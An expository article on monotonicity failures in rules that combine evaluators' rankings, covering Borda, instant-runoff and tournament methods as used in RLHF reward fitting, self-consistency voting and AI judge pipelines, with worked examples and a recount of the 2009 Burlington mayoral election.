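# When ranking an AI output higher makes it lose: perverse responses in rules that combine evaluators' rankings

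## How rankings are combined, and what counts as a perverse response

Companies that build AI models collect rankings of the models' outputs. People compare two answers and pick the better one. AI judges, which are language models prompted to grade other models' work, do the same at a larger scale. The evaluators disagree, so some procedure has to combine their rankings into one result. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, has examined such procedures since the eighteenth century, mostly for elections. Under some of these procedures, an evaluator can make a winning option lose by ranking it higher, even when nothing else changes.

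Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take two common painkillers together, and the model drafts three answers. Answer A is short and direct. Answer B covers the same ground and adds warnings about dosage. Answer C mostly tells the user to see a doctor. Three people and two AI judges rank the drafts:

| Evaluators | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 3 people | A, B, C |
| 2 AI judges | B, C, A |

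How these five rankings combine affects both deployment and training. In deployment, the combined ranking determines which answer the user sees or, when the options are whole models, which model the company ships. In training, developers reinforce responses that rank well, adjusting the model to give such responses more often, so a mistake in the ranking carries over to prompts that no evaluator looked at.

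### From a profile to a result

A *profile* is the full collection of rankings, one from each evaluator. An *aggregation rule* is any procedure that turns a profile into a result. Voting theorists call the evaluators voters, the outputs candidates and the rules voting methods, but the mathematics is the same whether or not a voter is a person. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) treats written principles as voters, so "prefer the less toxic response" supplies a ranking, just as a human annotator does.

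The *margin* of X over Y is the number of evaluators who rank X above Y minus the number who rank Y above X. In the example, A has a margin of 1 over B (three evaluators against two) and 1 over C, and B has a margin of 5 over C. A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority comparison, as A does here.

Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda wanted to measure how well an option does across all the rankings. With three options, the *Borda count* gives 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last, then adds them up. A collects 6 points, B 7 and C 2, so B wins. Both answers are correct by their own criteria, since a bare majority prefers A, but two evaluators rank it last and nobody ranks B below second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* describes the dispute between the two criteria as still unsettled.

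Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. If one evaluator ranks three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This loop is called a majority cycle, and rules based on margins need a way to handle it.

Rules also differ in the kind of thing they return. All four kinds occur in AI work, and the same five rankings can produce any of them:

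| Kind of result | A rule that returns it | Result for the five rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A winner | Choose the Condorcet winner | A |
| A ranking | Order the options by Borda count | B, A, C |
| Scores | Fit a Bradley–Terry model | B 1.55, A 1.24, C 0 |
| Probabilities | Draw an option at random, in proportion to Borda points | B 47%, A 40%, C 13% |

The *Bradley–Terry model* in the third row gives each option a score and models the probability that X beats Y as a logistic function of the score difference, 1/(1 + e^−(score of X − score of Y)). Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. Only score differences affect these probabilities, so C's score can be set to zero.

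A decision procedure that returns probabilities can be useful for AI because a language model already produces random outputs, and a company can split its traffic among several models. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) uses the margins between models to compute a maximal lottery, the set of probabilities over models that no other set beats on average in head-to-head comparison.

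### Monotonicity, upwards and downwards

*Monotonicity* means that moving an option up never hurts it. For rules that return winners, Holliday and Pacuit (2021) define it roughly as follows in *Measuring Violations of Positive Involvement in Voting*. Let F(P) be the set of winners at profile P, which has more than one member if there is a tie. Suppose x is in F(P) and one evaluator moves x up, leaving everything else in place, which gives a new profile P′. The rule is monotone if x is always in F(P′).

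For rules that return probabilities, f(P, x) is the probability that x is chosen at profile P. Monotonicity requires f(P′, x) ≥ f(P, x) when P′ is P with only x moved up. Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, call this condition "non-perverse", a term from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. They state it for a single swap of x with the option directly above it, which also covers larger moves because each is a series of such swaps.

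The probabilistic version is stricter. Peters (2024), in *Candidate Monotonicity and Proportionality for Lotteries and Non-Resolute Rules*, observes that if a rule's probabilities are monotone, then the set of options with a nonzero chance of winning is also monotone. The converse does not hold, because a rule could cut an option's chance from 60% to 10% when evaluators rank it higher. The option would remain in the set, but the response would still be perverse.

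There is less agreement about what monotonicity should require of scores. An option's score can fall while its rank stays the same, and a preferred option's lead over another can grow while both scores fall. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) therefore define several formal versions of monotonicity in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, after observing that training a model to prefer response y over response z can lower the probability of y.

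A failure for winners can be an *upward failure*, in which an evaluator raises a winner and it loses, or a *downward failure*, in which an evaluator lowers a loser and it wins. A deliberately silly rule shows both. Suppose a developer suspects that the top-scoring answer always flatters the judges, and so deploys whichever answer comes second in the Borda count. On the five rankings, that is A, with 6 points to B's 7. If one AI judge then moves A from last place to first, A rises to 8 points, B drops to 6, and the developer deploys B, which is an upward failure. Reversing the judge's change makes A win again, which is a downward failure.

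Reversing the same example gives a downward failure, in which A is losing with 8 points, a judge demotes it to last, and it wins. Every upward failure can be reversed this way, so a rule that has upward failures on some profiles also has downward failures on some profiles, and the definition of monotonicity doesn't need a separate clause for each. The distinction does matter for a particular profile, because whether the winner would have lost with more support and whether some loser would have won with less can have different answers.

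### Why adding up points is safe

Real rules fail for subtler reasons than the silly one, and it helps to know which rules cannot fail at all. The Borda count belongs to a family, the scoring rules, that give fixed points for each place in a ranking and add them up. Every one of them is monotone:

1. Let the rule give s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ sₘ points for first place, second place and so on down to last, and let an evaluator move x up from place k to place j.
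2. Then x gains sⱼ − sₖ, which is zero or more; each option that x overtakes slips one place and so gains nothing; all other options keep their points.
3. The total for x has not fallen and no rival's total has risen, so if x was ahead before, x is still ahead.

The argument also applies to x's score and rank, neither of which can get worse. The total number of points stays the same, so a lottery that gives each option a chance of winning proportional to its points is monotone too.

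The proof assumes that the points for each place are fixed in advance and that the list of options stays the same throughout the count. Nanson's method uses only Borda counts, but it drops every option that scores below the average and then recounts the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists it as non-monotone, along with instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. The proof also doesn't cover rules that rescale each evaluator's points after the rankings are submitted.

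### Neighbouring properties

An output can also gain support when a new evaluator is added. *Positive involvement* is the property that adding an evaluator who ranks the winner first never makes it lose. *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting* (2024) traces it to work by the mathematician Donald Saari in 1995. Holliday and Pacuit point out that positive involvement is logically independent of monotonicity, despite the resemblance. Instant-runoff voting satisfies positive involvement and violates monotonicity, and several well-known rules do the reverse. A developer who checks a rule for one kind of perverse response therefore can't infer whether it has the other.

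The property also extends to rules that choose the winner by lottery, at least for probabilities of zero and one. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (2026) gives a version in which adding an evaluator who ranks x first should never reduce x's chance of winning from above zero to zero, or from certainty to less than certainty.

*Participation* is broader, requiring that adding an evaluator who ranks x above y never changes the sole winner from x to y. Violations are harder to condemn because the new evaluator need not rank x first. Suppose the new evaluator ranks z first, x second and y third, in a profile with a majority cycle where z is the main threat to x and no threat to y. The new ranking strengthens z against x, so it may hurt x more than y even though it places x above y. For this reason, Holliday and Pacuit doubt that participation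 is compelling in profiles with cycles, but they regard violations of positive involvement as perverse without qualification. Scoring rules satisfy both properties, since the new evaluator gives x at least as many points as anything ranked below it.

Discussions of participation often focus on strategic voters, who may abstain if they see that a sincere ballot would backfire. With AI judges and written principles, the developer decides whether to add one to the panel. The practical worry is that adding a judge who favours the current best model could make that model lose. Holliday and Pacuit make a similar point about people, arguing that violations of participation are still perverse responses even in a society where everyone votes sincerely.

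*Maskin monotonicity*, named after the economist Eric Maskin, is a far stronger condition despite its confusingly similar name. It requires x to keep winning after any change in which no option passes x in anyone's ranking, however the other options move. The Borda count fails this condition. In the painkiller example, B wins by 7 points to 6. If the two AI judges swap A and C, each now ranks B first, A second and C third. A gains two points and wins by 8 to 7, although no evaluator has changed how they rank B against any other option. This result is not perverse, because A won after two evaluators ranked it higher.

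In 1977, Eitan Muller and Mark Satterthwaite published a theorem about rules that choose a single winner from three or more options and respect unanimity. As stated in *Distortion Under Public-Spirited Voting* (2023), any such rule that meets Maskin's condition is a dictatorship, meaning that it copies one fixed evaluator's favourite and ignores everyone else. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) states the same result but calls Maskin's condition simply "monotonic". A reader who takes that word in its ordinary sense would wrongly conclude that the Borda count is a dictatorship.

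Allowing randomness loosens the constraint considerably. Brandt and colleagues pair the non-perverse condition with a second one, that swapping x and y does not change the probability of any other option. Gibbard proved that the two conditions together are equivalent to strategyproofness, which means that no evaluator can gain by misreporting. The lottery in proportion to Borda points satisfies both without a dictator, but it is less decisive. Brandt and colleagues prove that, with at least three options and three evaluators, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance, where m is the number of options. This limit is two in three for the three answers about painkillers and one in five for ten candidate models.

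### Why theorists take failures seriously

An aggregation rule is useful because people can read a high ranking as support. If ranking an option higher sometimes makes it lose, a first-place ranking can count for or against the option, depending on what the other evaluators submitted. Both mathematicians and courts have objected to this. In 2008, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against a method of allocating parliamentary seats under which extra votes could make a party lose a seat.

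Holliday and Pacuit distinguish two reactions to a rule that violates such a property. One is to ask how often violations happen and to dismiss the problem if they are rare. The other is to treat a violation as a symptom of a misconceived principle for picking winners, which casts doubt on the rule's choices even in profiles where no violation appears. In elections, it is possible to study how often violations happen because officials sometimes publish the ballots. This is much harder in AI training, where finding a perverse response directly means changing one comparison, training again and looking for the difference. Judging a rule for AI training therefore depends more on its theoretical properties.

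### From voting to training on comparisons

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a *reward model*, which learns from these comparisons to score outputs. They use the scores to adjust the language model's *policy*, the probabilities with which it gives each possible response, towards high-scoring responses. The responses correspond to options, the annotators to evaluators, and the fitting step to the aggregation rule. Developers seldom describe the fitting step that way, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists RLHF among the machine-learning systems whose aggregation rule is implicit.

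*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the standard method, fitting a Bradley–Terry reward model, ranks responses the same way as an old voting rule, the Borda count, which orders them by average win rate. This holds if the preference shares for every pair are known and the model can give each response any score independently of the others. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the model's score, so a response with a higher actual rate must have a higher score.

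The scores in the table above are consistent with this. The fitted model predicts that A has a 42% chance of beating B and a 78% chance of beating C, while the true shares are 60% and 60%. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to the correct total of 120%. B scores higher than A, although a majority prefers A to B, because every annotator ranks B above C. Since the scores follow the Borda order, the reward ranking is also monotone. Under these ideal conditions, no annotator can lower a response's position in the reward ranking by ranking it higher.

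Many developers record only the majority's choice for each pair before fitting, which looks like removing noise from the labels. Halpern and colleagues explain that this turns the procedure into Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of head-to-head contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the decision is reversed and A is now the answer to reinforce.

An election has a fixed list of candidates, and in the textbook case every voter ranks them all. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, contrast this with training, where the possible responses are effectively infinite and each evaluator compares only a few sampled ones. The choice of sample affects the result. If the model had drafted only A and B, A would have won three to two under any rule that follows the majority, and a Bradley–Terry fit would also have ranked A first. Adding C, which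 every evaluator ranks below B, makes B the Borda winner even though no evaluator has changed their ranking of A and B.

Because nobody can compare every response, the reward model must also score responses it has never seen, based on their features. This breaks the assumption that scores are independent. A comparison that favours one response now shifts the weight on a feature, which changes the score of every response that shares the feature. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (2025) shows that this can lower the favoured response's own score. Hollender and Kraiczy examine reward models that are simple functions of a response's features and find cases where every principle prefers one response but the fitted model gives the other a higher reward. Replacing a linear reward model with a polynomial of any fixed degree does not prevent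 this. They also show that linear models do respect unanimous preferences under idealised assumptions about the data, with comparisons spread evenly over all directions in the space of features and equally far apart. This suggests that the choice of comparisons matters as well as the choice of rule.

The meaning of "moving an option up" is also less clear when the data are separate pairwise comparisons. An annotator might reverse an earlier choice, which resembles an evaluator revising a ranking. More often, an annotator adds a new comparison that ranks y above z. This resembles a new evaluator joining, except that the comparison covers only one pair and doesn't show whether y is the best response available. Neither classical property fits exactly, and a guarantee proved for one kind of change may not cover the other.

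In the standard formulation, the policy, which is the trained model that users interact with, gives each response a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(β × score), where a larger β means a stronger push towards high scores. If the three painkiller answers start out equally likely, β = 1 gives B 51%, A 38% and C 11%. With the same rankings and the same modest gap between the scores of A and B, β = 5 gives B 82%, A 18% and C almost nothing. Because the probabilities must sum to one, a response's probability depends on every rival's score as well as its own. A comparison can therefore raise the score of the response it favours and still make that response less likely, if it raises a rival's score by more.

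## Instant-runoff voting over a language model's ranked answers

Language models can give different answers to the same question because they choose each word partly at random. A method called self-consistency samples several responses to a question, each with its reasoning written out, and returns the most common answer. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) prompted the model to end each response with a ranking of the possible answers, from most to least likely, and used a voting rule to pick the final answer from those rankings. Each response acts as an evaluator and each possible answer is an option, although all the responses come from the same model.

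One of the rules Wang and colleagues tried is instant-runoff voting, in which an answer wins if it has more than half of the first places. If no answer does, the one with the fewest first places drops out, every ranking that had it on top passes to its next remaining answer, and the count starts again. They compared this rule with the Borda count and with mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second, 1/3 for a third and so on. Unlike instant runoff, those two rules are monotone, because they give fixed points for each place.

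### Does instant runoff pick better answers?

The experiments used six datasets and eight responses per question. Three of the datasets are multiple-choice: CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), ARC-Challenge (school science) and AQUA-RAT (algebra word problems). In the other three, the model has to propose its own candidate answers, usually four or five: WikiData (completing factual sentences), Date Understanding and Word Unscrambling. The ten models come from six families, all released in 2024. The table gives each rule's accuracy in per cent, averaged over the six datasets. "Majority vote" is ordinary self-consistency, which counts only the top answer in each response.

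| Model | Majority vote | Instant runoff | Borda | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.66 | 54.56 | 53.94 | 54.26 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.13 | 64.76 | 64.72 | 65.08 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 62.47 | 65.23 | 64.67 | 65.79 |
| Phi-3-4B | 67.73 | 69.34 | 68.63 | 69.53 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.03 | 71.98 | 71.90 | 72.08 |
| Phi-3-7B | 71.35 | 72.84 | 72.21 | 72.72 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.04 | 71.25 | 70.72 | 71.55 |
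| Gemma-2-9B | 73.45 | 75.55 | 75.31 | 75.40 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 71.36 | 76.30 | 76.21 | 76.69 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.93 | 87.41 | 87.09 | 87.30 |

Voting over rankings improves on the majority vote for every model, though GPT-4-turbo, the strongest, gains less than half a point. The choice of ranking rule matters much less. Averaged over the ten models, instant runoff adds 2.6 points, Borda 2.2 and reciprocal rank 2.7. Instant runoff beats Borda on all ten models, by 0.04 to 0.71 points. But reciprocal rank beats instant runoff on six, so a developer who wants the extra accuracy can get it from a monotone rule such as reciprocal rank.

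The results on individual datasets suggest why Borda trails. More than half of instant runoff's lead over Borda comes from AQUA-RAT, where instant runoff is ahead on eight models. On WikiData, Borda is ahead on seven. Borda gives an answer the same number of extra points for moving from second place to first as for moving from fifth to fourth. Reciprocal rank gives half a point for the first move and a twentieth for the second, and instant runoff counts only the current top answer in each ranking. When a model works through an algebra problem, its first choice probably carries most of the information and the order of the wrong answers very little. If so, the benefit comes from weighting first places heavily, and eliminating answers adds nothing.

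An earlier experiment with groups of AI agents supports the same conclusion. In *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) surveyed 52 systems in which several language models work together. In 23 of them a single agent makes the final decision, 13 count first choices or require consensus, one maximises a payoff function, and the other 15 have no specified way of deciding together. None used instant runoff. The researchers also had ten copies of a model rank the choices in multiple-choice tests and applied a range of rules to the rankings. Across 24 comparisons, covering eight models on three tests, instant runoff was more accurate than Borda in 12, less accurate in eight and equally accurate in four. Compared with a plain count of first places, which is monotone, it was more accurate in nine, less accurate in seven and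 equally accurate in eight.

### How a better ranking makes the answer lose

Suppose a model answers a question 17 times and the correct answer is A. The developer then improves the prompt. Two responses that had ranked A second now rank it first, and the other 15 don't change.

| Ranking, best first | Responses before | Responses after |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 8 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 0 |
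| C, A, B | 5 | 5 |

Before the change, A and B have six first places each and C has five. C drops out, its five rankings pass to A, and A beats B by 11 to 6. After the change, A has eight first places, B has four and C still has five. B now drops out and its four rankings pass to C. C beats A by 9 to 8, so the better prompt has changed the result from a right answer to a wrong one.

The Borda count ranks A first both times. A, B and C get 19, 18 and 14 points before the change and 21, 16 and 14 after it. Reciprocal rank also puts A first both times, and A's lead over its nearest rival grows from about 0.2 points to about 2.2.

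A loses to C because nine of the 17 responses place C above A, both before and after the change. A wins the original count only because C has one fewer first place than B and is eliminated before the final round. When A takes two first places from B, B is eliminated instead, and A faces C in the final round. A's margin over B rises from 5 to 9, but this doesn't help A because B has already been eliminated.

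*Closeness Matters* (Miller, 2012) gives the exact conditions under which ranking the winner higher can make it lose when there are three options. Let A be the winner and C the option with the fewest first places. Moving A from third place to second can't change the result, nor can giving A some of C's first places. Only giving A some of B's first places can make A lose. This is possible if and only if C beats A head to head and has more than a quarter of the first places.

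The quarter comes from a short calculation in which A, B and C start with a, b and c first places across n rankings. To push B below C, A has to take more than b − c first places from B. A must also take fewer than n/2 − a, so that it stays below half of the total and doesn't win outright. Both are possible only if n/2 − a is larger than b − c. Since a + b = n − c, this simplifies to c > n/4. In the example, C has 5 of 17 first places, or 29%. Miller's calculation assumes an electorate large enough to ignore ties and rounding to whole votes.

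In the same set of rankings, one output can lose by being ranked higher and another can win by being ranked lower. Miller gives an example with 100 rankings: 38 are Y, Z, X; 32 are X, Y, Z; and 30 are Z, X, Y. Z drops out and X wins. If nine of the 38 evaluators who rank X last move it to first, X loses to Z. If three of those 38 instead demote their favourite, Y, by putting Z above it, X drops out first and Y wins.

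Miller also examines options so similar that every evaluator ranks them next to each other. This can easily happen with open-ended answers, for instance when two candidates are phrasings of the same answer. A failure then only replaces one of the similar options with the other, which is harmless if they mean the same thing but matters if they look alike and one is wrong, as with two dates a day apart.

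### Why eight responses are almost safe

The example has 17 rankings because, with three options, no smaller number can fail without a tie somewhere in the count. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose A wins at first and C, with c first places, drops out. Without ties, A and B each have at least c + 1, so there are at least 3c + 2 rankings in total.
2. Some evaluators then raise A, and A loses. If C dropped out again, A would face B with at least as much support as before and would win. So B must drop out this time.
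3. Raising A gives C no new first places, so C still has at most c. B must have fewer than C, which means at most c − 1.
4. In the final, C collects at most its own first places and B's, which is 2c − 1. To beat A, this has to exceed half of all the rankings, and so half of 3c + 2.
5. The condition 2c − 1 > (3c + 2)/2 simplifies to c > 4. So c is at least 5, and there are at least 17 rankings.

With 14 rankings and c = 4, the final between C and A can get as close as 7 to 7.

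Wang and colleagues used eight responses per question, less than half of the minimum, so a failure there requires ties. Before the change, C has no more first places than either rival, so its number of first places, c, is at most 2. C gets at most 2c rankings in the final, since B may now tie with C, and it needs at least four of the eight. So c is exactly 2, and the final is a tie at 4 to 4. If there was no tie for last place before the change, the first places must have gone from 3, 3 and 2 to 4, 2 and 2.

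Their illustration of instant runoff happens to be such a case. With the letters changed to match the example above, it consists of three rankings A, B, C, three rankings B, C, A and two rankings C, A, B. C is eliminated and A beats B by 5 to 3. If A moves to the top of one of the B, C, A rankings, A has four first places, which is not more than half, and B and C have two each. If the tie-break removes B, its two rankings pass to C, and A and C are tied at four. If the second tie-break also favours C, A loses. If either tie goes the other way, A wins.

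Most of the questions in the experiment have four or five candidate answers instead of three. This doesn't create a new way to fail, at least where every response ranks every answer. Answers with no first places drop out at the start, and no votes transfer from them. If five answers had first places and only one had the fewest, there would have to be at least nine rankings, but there are eight. If four answers had first places, the counts must be 1, 2, 2 and 3. For a different answer to drop out first after A rises, some rival with at least two first places would have to lose them all to A. A would then have at least four of the eight, and no answer could beat it outright. If the same answer drops out first both times, three remain and the argument above applies.

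How the researchers break ties therefore matters. For open models, they compare the total log-probability the model gave each tied answer's words, and they let closed models choose among the tied answers. Neither method prevents C from being favoured twice. But ties are uncommon. With LLaMA-3-8B, instant runoff produced them on 3.8% of CommonsenseQA questions and 4.3% of WikiData questions. Most tied counts won't have the pattern a failure needs, so a perverse response at eight samples should be very rare. This is because the sample is small, though, and a developer who draws 20 or 50 responses per question to improve accuracy loses this protection.

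### Other rules that eliminate options

Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, characterised the rules that add up points and found that eliminating options one after another with such a rule is not a monotone procedure. Keskin, Sanver and Tosunlu (2022), in *Monotonicity violations under plurality with a runoff*, explain that this holds however the points are set. Instant runoff is the case that gives one point for a first place and none for any other place. Miller recounts that political scientists took little notice of Smith's finding until 1977, when Gideon Doron and Richard Kronick pointed out that it applies to the single transferable vote, whose single-winner form is instant runoff.

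Within one round, A's gain can only lower a rival's total. Between rounds, this lower total can decide which rival stays in. The relatives of instant runoff differ in how they choose the option to remove, and each of them can fail in the same way:

| Rule | What drops out | Rankings with which A wins | Change after which C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality with a runoff | All but the two options with the most first places | 42 ABC, 27 BCA, 24 CAB | Four BCA become ABC, and C beats A by 47 to 46 |
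| Coombs | The option with the most last places, repeatedly | 4 ABC, 3 CAB, 2 CBA, 1 BCA | Both CBA become CAB, and C beats A by 6 to 4 |
| Baldwin | The option with the lowest Borda count, repeatedly | 3 ABC, 2 BCA, 2 BAC, 4 CAB | Both BAC become ABC, and C beats A by 6 to 5 |

The example for plurality with a runoff comes from Keskin and colleagues, who study the rule because France uses it to elect presidents. With three options, the rule is the same as instant runoff. In the Coombs example, unlike the others, A gains no first places. It only climbs from last place to second in two rankings, but this pushes B into last place there, and B is eliminated instead of C.

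In the table, Baldwin's rule fails with fewer rankings than instant runoff, even though it uses the full rankings at every step and instant runoff looks only at first places. Baldwin's rule fails with 11 rankings and no ties, while instant runoff needs 17. Coombs fails with 10.

Nanson's method drops every option with a below-average Borda count at once. With three options, ranking the winner A higher cannot make it lose. The average doesn't change when A rises, and no rival gains points, so a rival that was below average before is still below it. A then faces at most one opponent, which it had already beaten before it rose. This guarantee doesn't extend to four or more options, because the second round is another Borda count, and its totals depend on which options the first round removed.

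### What the defenders of instant runoff reply

FairVote, an American group that campaigns for instant runoff in elections, has argued that the flaw is mostly a matter of presentation. According to FairVote's *Monotonicity and IRV*, extra first places by themselves never make a candidate lose. The damage comes from the support that a rival loses at the same moment, which changes the opponent in the final. The example with 17 rankings makes it possible to separate the two effects:

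| Change to the 17 rankings | First places for A, B, C | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6, 6, 5 | A beats B, 11 to 6 |
| Add two new rankings A, B, C | 8, 6, 5 | A beats B, 13 to 6 |
| Delete the two rankings B, A, C | 6, 4, 5 | C beats A, 9 to 6 |
| Turn the two rankings B, A, C into A, B, C | 8, 4, 5 | C beats A, 9 to 8 |

FairVote is right about the mechanism. Adding new supporters does not hurt A, a property called positive involvement. Removing two of B's supporters is enough to defeat A, and A's two extra first-place rankings make the defeat narrower.

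This defence is weaker than it looks, because the number of evaluators is often fixed. If a model gives 17 responses, A can gain a first place only by taking it from another answer. The same is true when a fixed panel of AI judges revises its rankings. In an election where turnout varies, a candidate can gain votes without a rival losing any. Here the two changes happen together, and the developer sees only that A was ranked higher and lost.

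FairVote also says that the result would have been the same if the voters who left the rival had chosen a fourth candidate. That depends on how those voters rank the other candidates. In the 17-ranking example, suppose the two rankings put a new answer, D, first and keep B, A, C in that order below it. D has the fewest first places and is eliminated, those two rankings return to B, and A still wins.

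Another objection is that such examples are unrealistic. In the textbook case that FairVote discusses, ten voters move a candidate from last place to first, skipping over their old second choice, which people seldom do. The example above only requires two responses to swap their top two answers. FairVote also points out that voters could exploit the flaw only if they knew a great deal about everyone else's rankings. This matters for elections, but sampled responses aren't strategic, and a developer has reason to worry about the wrong answer winning even if nobody intended it.

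Later defenders accept the flaw but argue that it brings a benefit. Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023), in *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, describe the rule as a series of head-to-head contests. Each contest leaves out voters whose favourite is a third candidate that finishes above the lower of the two being compared. In the example, A finishes ahead of B and B ahead of C, so the six responses with B on top don't count between A and C, and A leads by 6 to 5. After the change, B finishes last, its four remaining responses count, and C leads by 9 to 8. Hyman and colleagues justify this with freedom of association: members of one party should be able to choose between their own candidates without interference from another party's supporters. Eight samples from one model don't belong to parties, and there seems to be no reason to ignore some of them when comparing two answers.

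### Shortlists and knockouts for model outputs

Few AI systems use instant runoff under that name, but many eliminate some outputs before making a final comparison, because comparing every pair takes a lot of work. Such a system can respond perversely to a higher ranking for output A only if some rival can beat A in the final comparison and A's own ranking affects whether the two meet there.

If a judge scores each output separately and keeps the best three, raising A's score when A is already on the shortlist doesn't change the shortlist, because the order of A's rivals stays the same. If the shortlist is based on rankings instead, moving A above B lowers B's position and may let C replace B on the shortlist.

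Scores can lose this safety when a system converts them into shares. *Consider, Then Choose* (Huang, Teng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Runoff for models that must pick an option in one step, without writing out their reasoning. Such models' answers change with the order of the options. Runoff first asks the model about each option alone and turns the odds of "yes" against "no" into shares that sum to one. It keeps the smallest group of at least three top options that together hold at least 99% of the total. It then shows only this group to the model, in several rotated orders, and averages the results. In tests on two open models, shuffling the options changed none of Runoff's answers, compared with 18.6% of those from a single listing.

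Runoff could still violate monotonicity, which is a different property from insensitivity to order. Suppose options A, B, C and D have odds of 50, 30, 15 and 5. The top three hold 95% of the total, so all four go through. If A's odds rise to 500, the top three hold just over 99% and D is out, although D's odds are still 5. If the model chooses A from the list of four but B from the list of three, A loses because its score went up. Huang and colleagues note that options outside the shortlist can't influence the final choice, but A's score helps determine which options are left out.

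*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a single-elimination tournament to pick the best of eight sampled answers. Several AI verifiers vote on each match, and each judges one aspect, such as logical soundness. The method gave the best result in 14 of 15 combinations of model and task. If the bracket is fixed in advance, the method is monotone, meaning that an answer can't lose because the verifiers think better of it. Its possible opponents come from matches in which it takes no part, so it meets the same opponents and can only gain votes against them. A strong answer may still have an unlucky draw, as Guan and Du acknowledge.

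*Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) is a similar system, but it can lose this guarantee at the last step, when it computes final scores. It pairs answers at random, the judge scores both answers in each match, and an answer's final score is its average over all its matches. A better judgment can therefore lower an answer's final score, even though it doesn't lower the answer's chance of winning the tournament. Suppose A gets 6 out of 10 in its first match, loses, and finishes with an average of 6. If the judge had given it 8, A would have won and met a stronger answer. If A then got 3 in that second match, its average would be 5.5.

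Seeding brings back the mechanism of instant runoff. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for travel planning and research with rewards from a tournament among eight responses to the same request. An AI judge first seeds the responses by comparing each with a reference response. The top seed then meets the bottom seed, and so on, so that good responses don't knock each other out early. The further a response gets, the higher its reward, from 1 for the winner down to 0 for the last.

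Four responses are enough to show the problem. Suppose A beats B and D, B beats C and D, and C beats A. With the seeds in the order B, A, D, C, the opening matches are B against C and A against D. B and A win, A beats B in the final, and A gets a reward of 1. Now suppose the judge scores A higher against the reference response, making A the top seed. A then meets C in the opening match and loses. Its reward falls to 1/3 or 0, depending on how the system orders the two early losers. Both are below the group's average of 1/2, which training compares each reward with, so training now makes A less likely. A failure of this kind in deployment spoils one answer, but in training it teaches the model to avoid a response because the judge scored it higher.

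In other formats, earlier results determine later opponents. In a Swiss system, which Zhang and colleagues also tested, responses face others with the same record. A response that loses its first match may then beat two weak opponents and finish with two wins. If it wins the first match instead, it may lose to two strong opponents and finish with one win. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) compares each new response with the best, median and worst on a live leaderboard, so a response's position there affects how often it competes and against whom.

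A full round robin, in which every response meets every other and is scored by its share of wins, avoids all of this. Judging A more favorably can only add to its wins and take wins from its rivals. With eight responses, a round robin takes 28 comparisons, while the seeded knockout takes 14. In the travel-planning tests, agents trained with the round robin won 32.9% of their comparisons against a baseline, and agents trained with the seeded knockout won 32.5%. The knockout therefore halves the judging with almost no loss in average performance, but the developer has to decide whether that saving justifies a reward that can sometimes fall when a response is judged better.

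## Elections with published ballots: Burlington, Alaska and Scotland

An invented example can prove that instant runoff sometimes punishes a winner for gaining support, but measuring how often this happens takes many real sets of rankings, and large ones are public mainly for elections. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) describes a fast-growing literature built on ballots from Australia, Scotland and the United States. Anyone who has the ballots can change a few, rerun the count and see who wins. Miller calls an election *vulnerable* if some such change would produce an upward or downward failure, even if no voter actually changed their ballot.

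### Two elections, recounted

In 2009 Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by instant runoff. The last three candidates were Kiss, a Progressive, Montroll, a Democrat, and Wright, a Republican. Graham-Squire and McCune (2023), in *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022*, give the ballots, many of which name only one of the three:

| First choice | Kiss second | Montroll second | Wright second | No second choice | Total |
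|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiss | – | 2,043 | 371 | 568 | 2,982 |
| Montroll | 1,332 | – | 767 | 455 | 2,554 |
| Wright | 495 | 1,513 | – | 1,289 | 3,297 |

Montroll had the fewest first places and dropped out, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064.

Now suppose that 750 of Wright's supporters (450 who named only Wright and 300 who ranked Kiss second) had moved Kiss to the top of their ballots. Kiss rises to 3,732 first-place votes. Wright falls to 2,547, seven fewer than Montroll, and drops out. Of the remaining Wright ballots, 1,513 pass to Montroll and 195 to Kiss, so Montroll wins by 4,067 to 3,927.

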